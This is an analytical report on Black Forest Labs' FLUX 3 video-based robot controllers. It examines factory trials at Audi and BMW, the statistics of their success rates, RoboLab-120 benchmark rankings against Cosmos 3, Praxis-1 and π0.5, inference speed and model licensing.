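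In October Audi announced a trial with another supplier, Agile Robots of Munich. Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026) describes it as a proof of concept in the Production Lab. That article and Christa's *Agile Robots testet mobile Humanoide bei Audi* (2026) both report that the robots are supposed to take components out of bins and put them in the order the assembly stations need. This is similar to the kitting that mimic's robots do. Audi may have a use for both, since Agile's robots can move around, but it has evidently not settled on one supplier for this kind of work.

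FLUX-mimic is therefore probably at the pilot stage at Audi. No later statement from Audi or mimic puts it in series production.

### The July benchmark

mimic did publish numbers in July, from a test of its own. A real robot had to kit soft parts, and each controller got 20 autonomous trials. Air Street, the Black Forest Labs investor, gives the results for a preview version of FLUX-mimic and two competitors.

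| Controller | Training | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX-mimic | A mix of data, with no extra training on this task alone | 95% |
| Single-task policy | Heavy training on this task | 70% |
| π0.5 | Adapted using the same mix of data as FLUX-mimic | 55% |

If each trial was scored only as a pass or a fail, these rates correspond to 19, 14 and 11 successes. Two equally good controllers would show a gap as large as 19 to 11 less than 1% of the time, so the lead over π0.5 is fairly secure. The lead over the specialist is less secure, because a gap as large as 19 to 14 would occur about 9% of the time.

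However, the trials may not have been pass-or-fail. Black Forest Labs describes the figures in its chart as each model's "median success rate across 20 autonomous trials", but 20 passes and failures would give a single success rate, with no median to take. The wording would make sense if each trial had its own score, such as the share of parts placed in the right slots. A median of 95% would then mean that half of the trials scored at least 95%, not that the model completed the whole job in 19 of 20 trials.

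The July comparison with frozen backbones exaggerates the difference between video pretraining and image-and-text pretraining. FLUX-mimic still worked well and π0.5 never completed the task, but FLUX 3 had probably already trained on video of this task. The published training data for π0.5 includes no industrial tasks and comes mostly from robots with simple grippers. With its backbone frozen, π0.5 could not adapt its visual processing to foam parts and humanlike fingers. A fairer test would train both backbones on the same factory recordings before freezing them.

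Black Forest Labs also reports that the robot recovers from mistakes, for example by correcting itself and trying again when it misses a grasp. The company argues that this ability must come from the model's knowledge of the world, because no set of demonstrations can cover every mistake. But people who guide robots by remote control miss grasps too, and the demonstrations probably include many of their second attempts. mimic could test the argument by causing a kind of mistake that never occurs in the demonstrations.

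### The recordings behind the BMW study

The BMW study appeared in November. Chisari and colleagues visited car factories and listed about 40 jobs that people did by hand. They removed those that their robots lacked the dexterity, strength or reach to do. Their dataset has 55,217 recordings of 31 tasks, lasting 295.8 hours in total.

About 219 of those hours show people guiding robots by remote control. The other 77 show people doing the work themselves, wearing a torso camera and gloves with cameras at the wrists. Glove recordings are easier to collect because they don't require a robot, but they contain no robot movements, so the team used them only as video for pretraining the backbone. Eleven of the 31 tasks appear only in glove recordings.

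The team used two kinds of robot, at different locations: a pair of Franka arms with humanlike hands and a pair of Trossen arms with two-finger grippers. It tested four jobs:

- mounting a control unit on an aluminium bracket
- inserting a control unit into a tight fixture
- picking foam strut covers from a bin and placing them in a row of slots, the right way up
- fixing a cable to a door panel with three clips

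The tests used real car parts but took place in a dedicated cell with even lighting and a plain background. Each job had five or six starting arrangements. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job, and as a failure if it got stuck on one stage for 30 seconds. The study gives no cycle times, so a slow success counts as much as a fast one.

In *BMW Group Plant Landshut develops software for humanoid robotics in component production*, Seidel says that BMW generally tests new methods outside live production before piloting them. This study fits that first stage. The announcement also describes software development in Landshut that uses vision-language-action models, so BMW has not committed to video models either.

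### Results with humanlike hands

The single-task policy in the table is a smaller network with an image encoder pretrained on pictures and captions. The team trained a separate copy for each job, while FLUX-mimic and π0.5 each learned all the jobs together.

| Job, with Franka arms and hands | FLUX-mimic | Single-task policy | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control unit on bracket | 17 of 20 (85%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0 of 20 |
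| Control unit in fixture | 17 of 20 (85%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Foam covers in slots | 20 of 20 (100%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Cable on door panel | 11 of 18 (61.1%) | 10 of 18 (55.6%) | 1 of 18 (5.6%) |
| Average | 82.8% | 52.6% | 27.6% |

Seventeen successes in 20 trials is a rate of 85%, but a robot with a somewhat different true rate could easily produce the same count. If the true rate is p, the probability of exactly 17 successes is

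1,140 · p^17 · (1 − p)^3

where 1,140 is the number of ways to choose which three trials fail. The result is about 24% for p = 0.85, 7% for p = 0.7 and 1% for p = 0.6. Chisari and colleagues treat all rates as equally plausible beforehand in their charts. Doing the same here, and weighting each rate by the formula, puts 95% of the weight between 64% and 95%.

A robot handling one part a minute would fail 24 times in an eight-hour shift at the top of that range, 95%, and about 173 times at the bottom, 64%. Even the perfect score on the foam covers is consistent with a true success rate of about 84%. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, the team would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure. Löser's 99.9% isn't directly comparable to a success rate per trial, because it refers to the reliability of a whole installation, which can keep running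 after a dropped part if the robot picks it up again. Still, 20 trials are far too few to show whether a controller is ready for production.

The trials are much better at ranking the controllers. Across all four jobs, FLUX-mimic succeeded 65 times out of 78, the single-task policy 41 times and π0.5 22 times. Luck in the trials cannot plausibly explain gaps that large. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives, because several trials began from the same arrangement and training the same controller again might produce a different result.

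The results across jobs do not fit Black Forest Labs' argument especially well. If watching video teaches a network how soft things bend, FLUX-mimic should have its largest advantage with flexible parts. Its success rate was higher than the single-task policy's by 50 percentage points on the rigid control unit in its fixture, 35 on the bracket and 30 on the foam covers, but by less than six on the cable. FLUX-mimic reached the maximum score on the foam covers, so that gap may understate its advantage. The cable result is harder to explain, because FLUX-mimic had plenty of room to improve on the single-task policy but succeeded only one more time.

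The task is hard partly because the cable needs three clips. FLUX-mimic fixed all three about 61% of the time, which is the rate expected from a robot that fixes each clip 85% of the time, if the attempts are independent. By the same calculation, the single-task policy fixed each clip about 82% of the time. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026) points out that moving one section of cable can also shift the next, so the attempts are not really independent. Black Forest Labs lists cables among the materials that the system handles well at Audi.

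### A tie with grippers

On the Trossen arms, the team tested the two control-unit jobs.

| Job | FLUX-mimic, hands | π0.5, hands | FLUX-mimic, grippers | π0.5, grippers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control unit on bracket | 85% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Control unit in fixture | 85% | 30% | 70% | 60% |
| Average of the two | 85% | 15% | 60% | 60% |

Each controller succeeded in 24 of 40 trials with grippers. With so few trials, either one's true success rate could be about 20 percentage points higher than the other's.

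Chisari and colleagues suggest that π0.5 did better here because it had learned mainly from robots with grippers. To use it with the hands, they had to replace the layer that outputs its movements with an untrained one, because hands need more commands than grippers. This probably explains much of the difference, though π0.5 still placed the foam covers with the hands in 15 of 20 trials. On the bracket, it usually completed the early steps, including picking up the control unit, but then failed to position the unit precisely.

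FLUX-mimic may have fallen from 85% to 60% because the grippers are worse tools for these jobs, or because the team had less suitable recordings for them, but a mismatch with the hands does not explain the drop. The large advantage in the headline average comes from one combination of model and robot. The study provides no evidence that FLUX-mimic would serve a factory that already owns arms with ordinary grippers better than π0.5 would. The result with hands matters more to mimic's own business, because the company develops dexterous hands.

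FLUX-mimic's 30-point lead over the single-task policy on the Franka arms is better evidence of its quality than its 55-point lead over π0.5. The single-task policy had no earlier robot training that could be mismatched to the test, and it beat π0.5 by 25 points on average. Since a small single-task model beat a well-known general model by that much, π0.5 was probably tested under conditions that didn't suit it.

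### One hour, two hours, thirty-two

To find out how many demonstrations each controller needs, the team trained all three on the foam covers alone, with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours of data. It tested each version 40 times. FLUX-mimic had the highest success rate at every amount:

- With one hour it reached 45%, compared with 7.5% for the single-task policy and 2.5% for π0.5.
- With two hours it reached 77.5%.
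- With eight hours it reached 95%.
- With 32 hours it reached 92.5%, compared with 70% for the single-task policy and 82.5% for π0.5.

The drop between eight and 32 hours was one trial out of 40, so performance had probably levelled off. At 32 hours FLUX-mimic led π0.5 by four trials, a gap that chance would produce fairly often. Its clear advantage is in learning from little data. With enough demonstrations the two may be nearly equal on this task, even with hands that π0.5 had not been trained on.

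With two hours of demonstrations, FLUX-mimic did about as well as π0.5 with 32 hours (31 successes against 33), so it needed roughly a sixteenth of the data. The share would be larger if π0.5 did nearly as well with 16 hours as with 32. Chisari and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that FLUX-mimic does better than both competitors with a quarter of the data.

These budgets count only the demonstrations used to train the controller. The "two hours" version used two hours of video with matching robot movements, but its backbone's pretraining had already included video from all the foam-cover recordings. π0.5 had not been pretrained on that video. The experiment therefore shows that FLUX-mimic needs few recordings with robot movements after pretraining on plenty of video of the same job.

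A factory would not have that video for a new job, but it could collect some by giving workers camera gloves. This would be much cheaper than tying up a robot, and may be the most valuable part of mimic's approach. The team could have tested it by recording an hour or two of robot demonstrations for one of the 11 tasks that appear only in glove recordings and measuring the success rate, but it tested only the four main jobs. As MoveTheNeedle.news also notes, it is still unknown how much training FLUX-mimic would need for a job that appears nowhere in its training data.

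### Can 30 minutes be enough?

mimic attached a condition to its July claim that 30 minutes of robot data can be enough: it depends on how difficult the task is. Robot recordings in the BMW study last about 20 seconds on average, so half an hour would be around 90 demonstrations.

The other part of the claim, that earlier approaches needed 30 hours or more, is reasonably well supported. On the foam covers, the two competing controllers were still at 70% and 82.5% after 32 hours.

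The 30-minute figure does not hold for this task. One hour gave a success rate of 45%, and half an hour would presumably give less. Between two hours and one, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) fell from 3.4 to 0.8, a factor of about four. If they fell by the same factor again, half an hour would give a success rate of about 16%. Two measurements are too few for a reliable estimate, but a rate near 90% seems very unlikely.

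An easier task might need less. Placing a rigid block in an open tray requires little precision, while the foam covers have to go in the right way up and change shape when the robot lifts them. If so, the two results are consistent, but the claim is less relevant to Audi, which wants robots for the difficult jobs.

The starting point could matter more. For the test with different amounts of data, the team trained FLUX-mimic on a single task, apparently with an action expert that had learned no other. A customer would probably receive a controller that had already learned to use the hands on dozens of jobs. That controller would only have to learn what is different about the new job, for which 30 minutes is much more plausible. The July benchmark supports this slightly, because the controller with no extra training on the kitting task scored highest, although its general training may well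 have included that task.

mimic gave no success rate, so it may also have a lower one in mind, or may count on people to correct the robot during its first days at work. Humanoid.Guide's *FLUX-mimic*, a directory entry based on mimic's own account, states that setting up a new task takes "a few hours". If that means hours of demonstrations, it agrees with the BMW results much better than 30 minutes does.

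For now, the better-supported estimate is that a moderately difficult job takes two to eight hours of demonstrations, if the backbone has already been trained on video of that job. That is still a good result, because an operator could record eight hours of demonstrations in a day or two, while a conventional robot cell can take months to engineer.

### How much of the credit belongs to FLUX 3

FLUX-mimic succeeded in all 20 trials with the foam covers, but in only 13 of 20 when the team trained it without the video loss. Two equally good controllers would show a gap this large less than 1% of the time, though the team ran this comparison on only one job.

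When the team fine-tuned FLUX 3 on actions alone, it succeeded 13 times on this job, compared with 15 for π0.5 and 14 for the single-task policy, so its pretraining gave no visible advantage over these competitors. The pretrained model may have had useful knowledge, since the frozen backbone did well in July, and training on actions alone may have damaged it. Much of FLUX-mimic's lead on this job seems to come from continued video prediction during training, which developers can do with any video model.

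The study by Chisari and colleagues supports the general idea of building robot controllers on video models, at least for humanlike hands and limited demonstrations. It did not compare FLUX 3 with another video backbone, so it cannot show that FLUX 3 is a better foundation. It also cannot show that learning sound and still images together with video helped the robot, which takes no sound as input.

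mimic was well placed to make the comparison, because it had already built mimic-video on NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2. It could train that model on the same 296 hours of factory video, give it the same action expert and demonstrations, and run the same four jobs. If the two controllers scored about the same, mimic's recordings and training method would deserve most of the credit, and a carmaker could choose its video backbone largely on price and speed.

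## FLUX 3 Action and its rivals on robot benchmarks

The BMW study left open whether FLUX 3 is a better starting point for robots than another company's video model. NVIDIA's ranking of robot models on 120 simulated tasks gives some evidence. It includes FLUX 3 Action, the open-weight model that Black Forest Labs released in September 2026, as well as NVIDIA's own Cosmos 3, Runway's Praxis-1 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. FLUX 3 Action had the highest score when it came out. By early December it was tied for sixth place, and one of the models above it was a vision-language-action model.

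### Predicting video and movement together

FLUX 3 Action takes in camera images, the robot's current state and a written instruction. It predicts the next 2.13 seconds of movement, which would be 32 actions at 15 per second, a common rate for this type of robot. One network predicts both the movement and the video the cameras should record during that time, without the separate action expert that FLUX-mimic uses.

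The video and action tokens both start as random noise, and flow matching turns them into clean data together. At each step, each set of tokens can use information from the other. The program can skip turning the video into pixels because nobody has to look at it.

Predicting video and actions together is slow because video takes so many tokens. Fast-WAM and ImageWAM save time by not generating future video when running on the robot, but Black Forest Labs argues that limiting how video and actions interact changes what such a model can do. The company kept joint prediction and made its model smaller and faster.

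One saving concerns guidance, the technique that strengthens a prompt's influence. The network runs twice at every step, with the prompt and without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

v = v_0 + w·(v_p − v_0)

Here v_p is the velocity with the prompt, v_0 is the velocity without it, and w sets the guidance strength. If v_0 is −1, v_p is −3 and w is 1.5, the program uses −1 + 1.5·(−2) = −4. Guidance distillation trains the network to output −4 directly, so each step needs one pass instead of two.

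Step distillation goes further and replaces the whole series of steps with one. In the earlier example with the values 2 and −2, getting from noise of −1 to the value −2 took four small steps. In its simplest form, step distillation uses that result as the target and trains the network to go from −1 to −2 in one step.

Black Forest Labs offers base, guidance-distilled and step-distilled versions of FLUX 3 Action. The guidance-distilled version is 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the base version and scores slightly higher, according to Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026), a machine-written summary of a MarkTechPost article. The step-distilled version is faster still but loses about four percentage points.

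### From general video to one robot arm

After pretraining the FLUX 3 backbone, the company trained it in a middle stage on some of the pretraining data mixed with video that has matching actions. The video came from video games, people's hands, handheld grippers and fourteen kinds of remote-controlled robots. Most of these sources share one action format, EE50, which is a list of 50 numbers. In principle, this lets the network apply what it learns from a hand closing around a cup to a gripper. For the benchmark, the last stage adapted the model to the Franka arm used in the DROID recordings.

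Games are an easy source of data for the middle stage because the computer can log every button press along with the frame that follows. A model can also fail in a game thousands of times without breaking anything. Black Forest Labs also uses games to test how well the model navigates from what is on the screen. The company has in mind agents that operate computers, since these also have to react quickly. But a button press involves none of the contact forces that make a plastic latch hard to close, so playing well would be little evidence that a model could do factory work.

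### RoboLab-120

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark, which NVIDIA runs in its robot simulator. The 120 tasks include picking and placing, stacking, rearranging objects and using tools, according to NVIDIA's *RoboLab* code repository. Each task has a written instruction, and software checks conditions, such as whether the banana is in the bowl, to determine whether the robot succeeded. Most controllers get ten attempts at each task, or 1,200 in total.

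All the tasks were new when the benchmark appeared, so a controller can't rely on having been trained on them. They are still fairly narrow. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes RoboLab as a benchmark of pick-and-place tasks and says that NVIDIA's staff run the experiments. NVIDIA therefore tests its own models alongside its competitors', although its models no longer rank near the top.

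FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 515 of 1,200 attempts, or 42.9%. Cosmos 3 Nano reached 36.8% and π0.5 reached 28.0%. A single run of this size has a standard error of up to 1.4 percentage points, so FLUX 3 Action's leads over both models are unlikely to be due to chance.

Black Forest Labs reports a success rate of 42.92% in its results table, which matches the 515 successes in 1,200 attempts on NVIDIA's leaderboard. It reports 42.24% for the guidance-distilled version. That figure is probably an average over several runs, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes in 1,200 attempts and its reported standard error is only 0.36 points. The two figures differ by about eight successes per 1,200 attempts, which is well within the noise, and they may describe the same version.

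The company reports 38.3% for the step-distilled version in its text and 37.92% in its chart. The chart figure is for the model with its numbers stored in 8 bits (FP8), and the text figure may be for 16 bits (BF16). The company says this version outperforms every other open controller, but it leads Cosmos 3 Nano by at most 1.5 points. Cosmos 3 Nano's score is uncertain by about that much, so it is safer to call the two level.

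### The ranking in December

| Rank | Controller | Type | Parameters | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AMP1 | Language-model agent | – | 86.0% |
| 2 | SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | – | 57.1% |
| 3 | Lakeside | "LWM" | 5 billion | 51.0% |
| 4 | BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 8 billion | 49.2% |
| 5 | Praxis-1 | WAM | 27.3 billion | 46.2% |
| 6 (tie) | FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 7 billion | 42.9% |
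| 6 (tie) | Cosmic | Planner with learned models | about 350 million | 42.3% |
| 8 | Cosmos 3 Nano | WAM | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| 11 (tie) | π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| 13 | Cosmos 3 Edge | WAM | 4 billion | 22.9% |

The table omits several lower-ranked systems. The order may not change for some time, since NVIDIA has paused submissions while it revises the process.

FLUX 3 Action's tie with Cosmic makes it harder to read the ranking as a test of physical understanding. Cosmic has about a twentieth of FLUX 3 Action's parameters. NVIDIA labels it "TAMP+FM", which most likely means that it combines a foundation model with task and motion planning, an older approach in which software computes a path for the arm. Cosmic also gets depth images, which FLUX 3 Action does not. Knowing accurately where objects are seems to be enough for many of these tasks.

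FLUX 3 Action has advantages over π0.5 in speed and smoothness, which the success rate doesn't measure but which would matter in a factory. Its gripper moved at 7.4 centimetres per second on average, compared with 5.4 for π0.5, and it also scored better on NVIDIA's measure of smoothness.

### Real-time factor and latency

Black Forest Labs measures speed mainly by real-time factor, the computing time divided by the duration of the motion it produces:

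real-time factor = computing time / duration of motion

A controller with a factor of 0.1 needs a tenth of a second to compute one second of movement. Anything below 1 can in principle keep up with the robot. Latency is the time a single prediction takes, which is the real-time factor multiplied by the length of the predicted movement. On a B200, one of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, the figures are:

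| Controller | Real-time factor | Motion per prediction | Latency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX 3 Action, step-distilled | 0.015 | 2.13 s | 0.032 s |
| π0.5 | 0.032 | 1.0 s | 0.032 s |
| FLUX 3 Action, guidance-distilled | 0.048 | 2.13 s | 0.102 s |

The step-distilled version of FLUX 3 Action is about twice as fast as π0.5 by real-time factor. Each prediction takes the same time in both models, but FLUX 3 Action makes predictions half as often. The guidance-distilled version needs one and a half times as much computing as π0.5 per second of motion, but its latency is more than three times as long. Cosmos 3 Nano has a real-time factor of 0.150. If it predicts 32 actions at a time, as the smaller Cosmos 3 Edge does, each prediction would take about a third of a second.

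Real-time factor is the right measure for deciding how many chips to buy, but it is a poor guide to how soon a robot detects a change, such as a cup slipping. In theory, one B200 could serve about 66 robots with the step-distilled model, 31 with π0.5, 20 with the guidance-distilled model and six with Cosmos 3 Nano.

The comparison also assumes that the robot carries out the whole prediction. A robot that moves for two seconds without using new images will miss much of what happens in that time. FLUX-mimic replaces its predicted actions with new ones every 0.53 seconds. If all the controllers did the same, the step-distilled model would lose its advantage over π0.5, because each would need 0.06 seconds of computing per second of motion. The guidance-distilled model would need 0.19 seconds.

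π0.5 could probably run faster, too, since Black Forest Labs tested it only with 16-bit numbers. Against Cosmos 3 Nano the advantage is much clearer. With 8-bit numbers, the base and guidance-distilled versions have real-time factors 1.52 to 3.95 times lower than Cosmos 3 Nano's, depending on the chip.

None of this affects the RoboLab ranking much, since a simulator can presumably pause while the controller computes. This helps slow systems, most of all language-model agents.

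Le Fil IA reports that FLUX 3 Action needs 32 GB of graphics memory at 16-bit precision or 24 GB at 8-bit, but NVIDIA's leaderboard lists 69 GiB. The higher figure may come from a setup that runs several simulated robots at once, but a buyer with a 32 GB card would want to check that the model fits.

### Thirty trials on a real arm

Positronic Robotics, a company that tests robot controllers, also compared three of these models on a real arm. The evaluation was blind, which usually means the people handling the robot don't know which model is controlling it. Le Fil IA reports 28 successes in 30 attempts for FLUX 3 Action, 27 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 13 for π0.5.

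A difference of one success in 30 attempts is too small to show which controller is better. If both video-based controllers had a true success rate of about 92%, their scores would still differ in roughly four out of five such tests. A score of 28 out of 30 is compatible with any true rate from about 78% to 99%, and 27 out of 30 with any from 73% to 98%. Telling a 93% controller from a 90% one with reasonable confidence would take around 1,100 attempts with each. In arguing for simulated tests, NVIDIA similarly notes that a measured rate of 90% is still uncertain by about two percentage points either way after 1,030 attempts.

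Equally good controllers would almost never finish 15 successes apart, so both video-based models were better than π0.5 at the tasks tested.

That job must have been much easier than the average RoboLab task, because all three models did far better on it than in simulation. In Positronic's own benchmark, described in *Introducing PhAIL*, a Franka arm moves objects from one box to another, with hundreds of runs per model. If the FLUX 3 Action test used a similar job, it measured reliability at a single routine task, while RoboLab measures how well a controller handles unseen instructions. A factory would mostly want evidence of reliability at a routine task, but from hundreds of attempts rather than 30.

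### Adding a model that reasons

FLUX 3 Action predicts about two seconds ahead, which is too short to plan a task like moving a box to reach a mug. Black Forest Labs therefore paired it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose reasoning model. In such a pair, the reasoning model selects the next step and the smaller model controls the movement.

Astra can also control a robot on its own. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI employee giving Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, with which it painted a recognisable Golden Gate Bridge after five iterations. But reasoning about every movement is slow and expensive.

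| | Successful episodes | Cost per success | Time per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra alone, highest effort | 100% | $13.47 | more than 16 minutes |
| Astra at low effort with FLUX 3 Action | 90% | $8.77 | 8 minutes |

The company's claim of up to "53.64% more success per dollar" seems to come from these two rows. Each success costs $8.77 with the pair and $13.47 with Astra alone, so the pair achieves 13.47/8.77 = 1.536 times as many successes per dollar, or 53.6% more. Rounding in the two prices would explain the small difference from the company's figure.

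The pair also ran Astra at low effort, so some of the saving may come from that change rather than from FLUX 3 Action. Running Astra alone at low effort would show how much, provided it still succeeded often enough to be useful. The calculation also counts only the money spent on running a failed episode, which is fine in a simulator but not with a real robot that could drop a control unit.

Both prices are far too high for ordinary work. A person earning $30 an hour costs $4 for eight minutes and would need only seconds to put a mug in a box. Reasoning models may become much cheaper, which would reduce both bills, because most of the $8.77 presumably also goes to Astra. A fast controller is more likely to keep saving time than money.

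Language-model agents are an alternative to video-based controllers. Le Fil Robotique's *GPT-6-Astra a-t-il atteint l'intelligence incarnée ?* (2026) summarises a technical report that tested Astra on 12 robot benchmarks and also tried it as the planner for π0.5. The top two systems on RoboLab are also language-model agents, and the better one has twice FLUX 3 Action's success rate. On the hardest 17 tasks, AMP1 succeeded 79% of the time and FLUX 3 Action 28%. For instructions that take some thought, a good planner seems to matter much more than the choice of video backbone.

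### How Cosmos 3 and Praxis-1 differ

NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs How World Action Models Reshape Robot Manipulation* explains that Cosmos 3 writes text one token at a time, like a chatbot, and produces everything else, including actions, by removing noise step by step. It comes in sizes of 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. *NVIDIA Puts a 4B World Model on the Robot* describes the smallest, Cosmos 3 Edge, as a reasoning network joined to a generator that outputs actions.

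NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on about 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million samples with actions, which include driving and camera movements as well as robot work. If the videos averaged ten seconds, they would total about a million hours. Black Forest Labs says it used tens of millions of hours. NVIDIA then fine-tuned the two smaller sizes of Cosmos 3 for the DROID arm, and these are the versions in the ranking.

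Runway's *Praxis-1* describes the model of the same name as an attempt to use the company's video pretraining for robot control. Like FLUX 3 Action, the model predicts video and actions together. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the network's 27 billion parameters. This saves computation but not memory, because all the parameters have to be loaded. NVIDIA lists the model at about 70 GB. Runway announced Praxis-1 in September with three robot makers as partners, whose machines range from a two-armed packing station to a legged humanoid, and released the weights in November.

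NVIDIA sorts the RoboLab tasks by difficulty and by the skill they need, and a task can count toward more than one skill.

| RoboLab tasks | FLUX 3 Action | Cosmos 3 Nano | Praxis-1 | π0.5 | BiMind v0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 49.1% | 40.6% | 46.9% | 29.7% | 51.6% |
| Moderate | 39.2% | 35.4% | 47.9% | 31.5% | 52.6% |
| Complex | 28.2% | 25.3% | 40.0% | 13.5% | 32.4% |
| Relational (counting, positions) | 49.5% | 49.3% | 49.3% | 33.8% | 58.6% |
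| Visual (colour, size, kind of object) | 35.6% | 26.1% | 38.3% | 23.8% | 40.7% |
| Procedural (stacking, turning, handling) | 35.9% | 27.3% | 40.0% | 21.8% | 43.6% |

Praxis-1's overall lead over FLUX 3 Action is small enough that it could be due to chance. On moderate and complex tasks combined, however, Praxis-1 succeeded in 255 of 560 attempts and FLUX 3 Action in 201, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. FLUX 3 Action did slightly better on simple tasks. It is probably weaker at tasks that take several steps, where the extra capacity of a model four times its size may help.

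FLUX 3 Action and Cosmos 3 Nano did almost equally well on relational tasks, with 208 and 207 successes out of 420. These tasks depend on understanding an instruction such as "put the two mugs left of the plate", and Cosmos 3's language training may have made up for weaker control. FLUX 3 Action led by about nine points on both visual and procedural tasks. The procedural lead would be expected from Black Forest Labs' argument, but the visual tasks depend more on recognising objects than on physics.

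### Video backbones in general, or FLUX 3 in particular

The best evidence for Black Forest Labs' argument that video pretraining helps a model learn actions comes from the company's own experiment. Le Fil IA reports that a model trained only on DROID recordings stayed below 1% on RoboLab, while one pretrained on video before training on the same recordings reached 11.6%. This comparison is close to a direct test of that argument.

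But 11.6% is far below 42%, so unless the experiment was much smaller than the real training run, most of the final score came from the middle stage, with its data from games, hands and fourteen kinds of robot. π0.5, which had extensive and varied robot training but no video prediction, scores 28%. Varied recordings with actions seem to matter at least as much as the backbone, as Physical Intelligence has long argued.

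RoboLab's lowest-ranked controller, paligemma-binning, allows a rough comparison with a backbone pretrained on images and text. It appears to be PaliGemma fine-tuned on DROID with an older way of encoding actions. It scored 3.4%, compared with 11.6% for the pretrained FLUX model. This favours video pretraining, but the FLUX model is probably more than twice as large and uses a better method for actions, so the backbone may account for only part of the difference.

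The rest of the ranking gives video backbones mixed support. BiMind v0.5, a VLA with eight billion parameters, beats FLUX 3 Action in every row of the table above, including the procedural tasks, where knowledge of physics should help most. Cosmos 3 Edge is slightly larger than π0.5 but scores five points lower. DreamZero, a world action model with 14 billion parameters, also scores lower than π0.5. Video prediction can produce a good controller, but BiMind shows that it isn't necessary on these tasks.

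The benchmarks support FLUX 3 in particular more strongly than the factory tests could. FLUX 3 Action beats Cosmos 3 Nano by six points with less than half the parameters, and size clearly matters for Cosmos 3, which scores 22.9% with 4 billion parameters and 36.8% with 16 billion. Based on those two scores, a seven-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 might score about 28%, some 14 points below FLUX 3 Action. Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and NVIDIA built the smaller model to run on the robot itself, but the gap at equal size is probably larger than six points.

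The cause of that difference is less clear. The two companies used different general video, different recordings with actions and different fine-tuning, and Black Forest Labs writes that "the fine-tuning recipe is just as important as the weights". Better-looking video does not seem to explain the difference, since viewers on Arena preferred FLUX 3's clips to Runway's by a wide margin in August, yet Praxis-1 scores higher on RoboLab. This evidence is weak, though, because Runway may have used a newer video model for Praxis-1 than the one on Arena.

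Predicting something besides ordinary frames may help more than a better video model. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that frames compressed for their appearance give a network no direct signal about depth or which object is which. Its six-billion-parameter model also predicts 3D geometry and the features of a separate vision network. The paper reports results two to six times better than the strongest competitors on precise two-armed tasks with real robots, at a higher speed than π0.5. The same weights can predict everything or, when time is short, only actions, whereas FLUX 3 Action needs separate weights for each speed.

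Separating the backbone's effect from the training recipe's would require training FLUX 3 and Cosmos 3 on the same recordings with actions and fine-tuning both in the same way. Outsiders can't do this properly with FLUX 3 Action, because its weights already reflect the middle stage of training. They would need the FLUX 3 backbone from before that stage, which Black Forest Labs has not released.

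## Who can use the models, and with what safeguards

The closest thing to that backbone in the July launch plan was FLUX 3 Dev, a planned open-weights model for video, sound, images and actions. VentureBeat noted at the launch that this was much broader than earlier "Dev" releases, which handled only images. It also reported that the open versions were due before the end of the year. Black Forest Labs had not released FLUX 3 Dev by early December 2026.

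| Model | Promised in July | Position in early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX 3 Video | API and private access to the weights | Both on offer |
| FLUX 3 Image | API and private access to the weights | Both on offer; anyone can download the smaller Image Klein |
| FLUX 3 Action | Selected partners | Anyone can download the weights |
| FLUX-mimic | Selected partners | Tested at Audi and BMW, no public download |
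| FLUX 3 Dev | Open weights | Not released |

When FLUX 3 Image came out, gen-ai.news expected open weights within a few weeks. Image Klein arrived on time, but the weights of the full image model and of FLUX 3.1 Image have stayed private. Black Forest Labs says companies can license FLUX weights, train them further on their own products with help from its engineers, and run the result on their own machines.

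The two FLUX 3 models that anyone can download cover still images and robot control. The main capability they lack is generating video with sound. FLUX 3 Action predicts video, but only of what a robot's cameras are about to record. A researcher studying how FLUX 3 represents the sound of a collision can buy clips through the API but cannot examine the model's internal features. Esmati and colleagues could run their physics probes on Wan only because Alibaba had released its weights.

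### What the licences allow

Black Forest Labs' *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* (2026) explains that the two sizes of its downloadable FLUX.2 klein model have different licence terms. The 4-billion-parameter version has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the legal notices. The 9-billion-parameter version is free only for "non-commercial and non-production use" under the company's *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, and a business has to buy a separate licence.

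Image Klein has a newer licence, the FLUX Kommunity License. Black Forest Labs named it in the announcement but did not say which businesses have to pay. In the company's catalogue of open models, only the small FLUX.2 klein is labelled Apache 2.0, and the company sells commercial licences for running open weights. Some commercial users of Image Klein probably have to pay, so a business should read the licence before building a product on the model.

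Prices for earlier models suggest what such a licence might cost. In Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025), the standard commercial licence cost $999 a month for up to 100,000 images, plus one cent for each further image. Through the API, Image Klein costs from $0.009 per image, or $900 for 100,000, and API prices include commercial rights, according to the company's help page. If a licence for Image Klein costs about as much as the old one, a business would not save money by running the model itself, even before paying for hardware. It might still do so for other reasons, such as keeping customers' photographs on its own computers.

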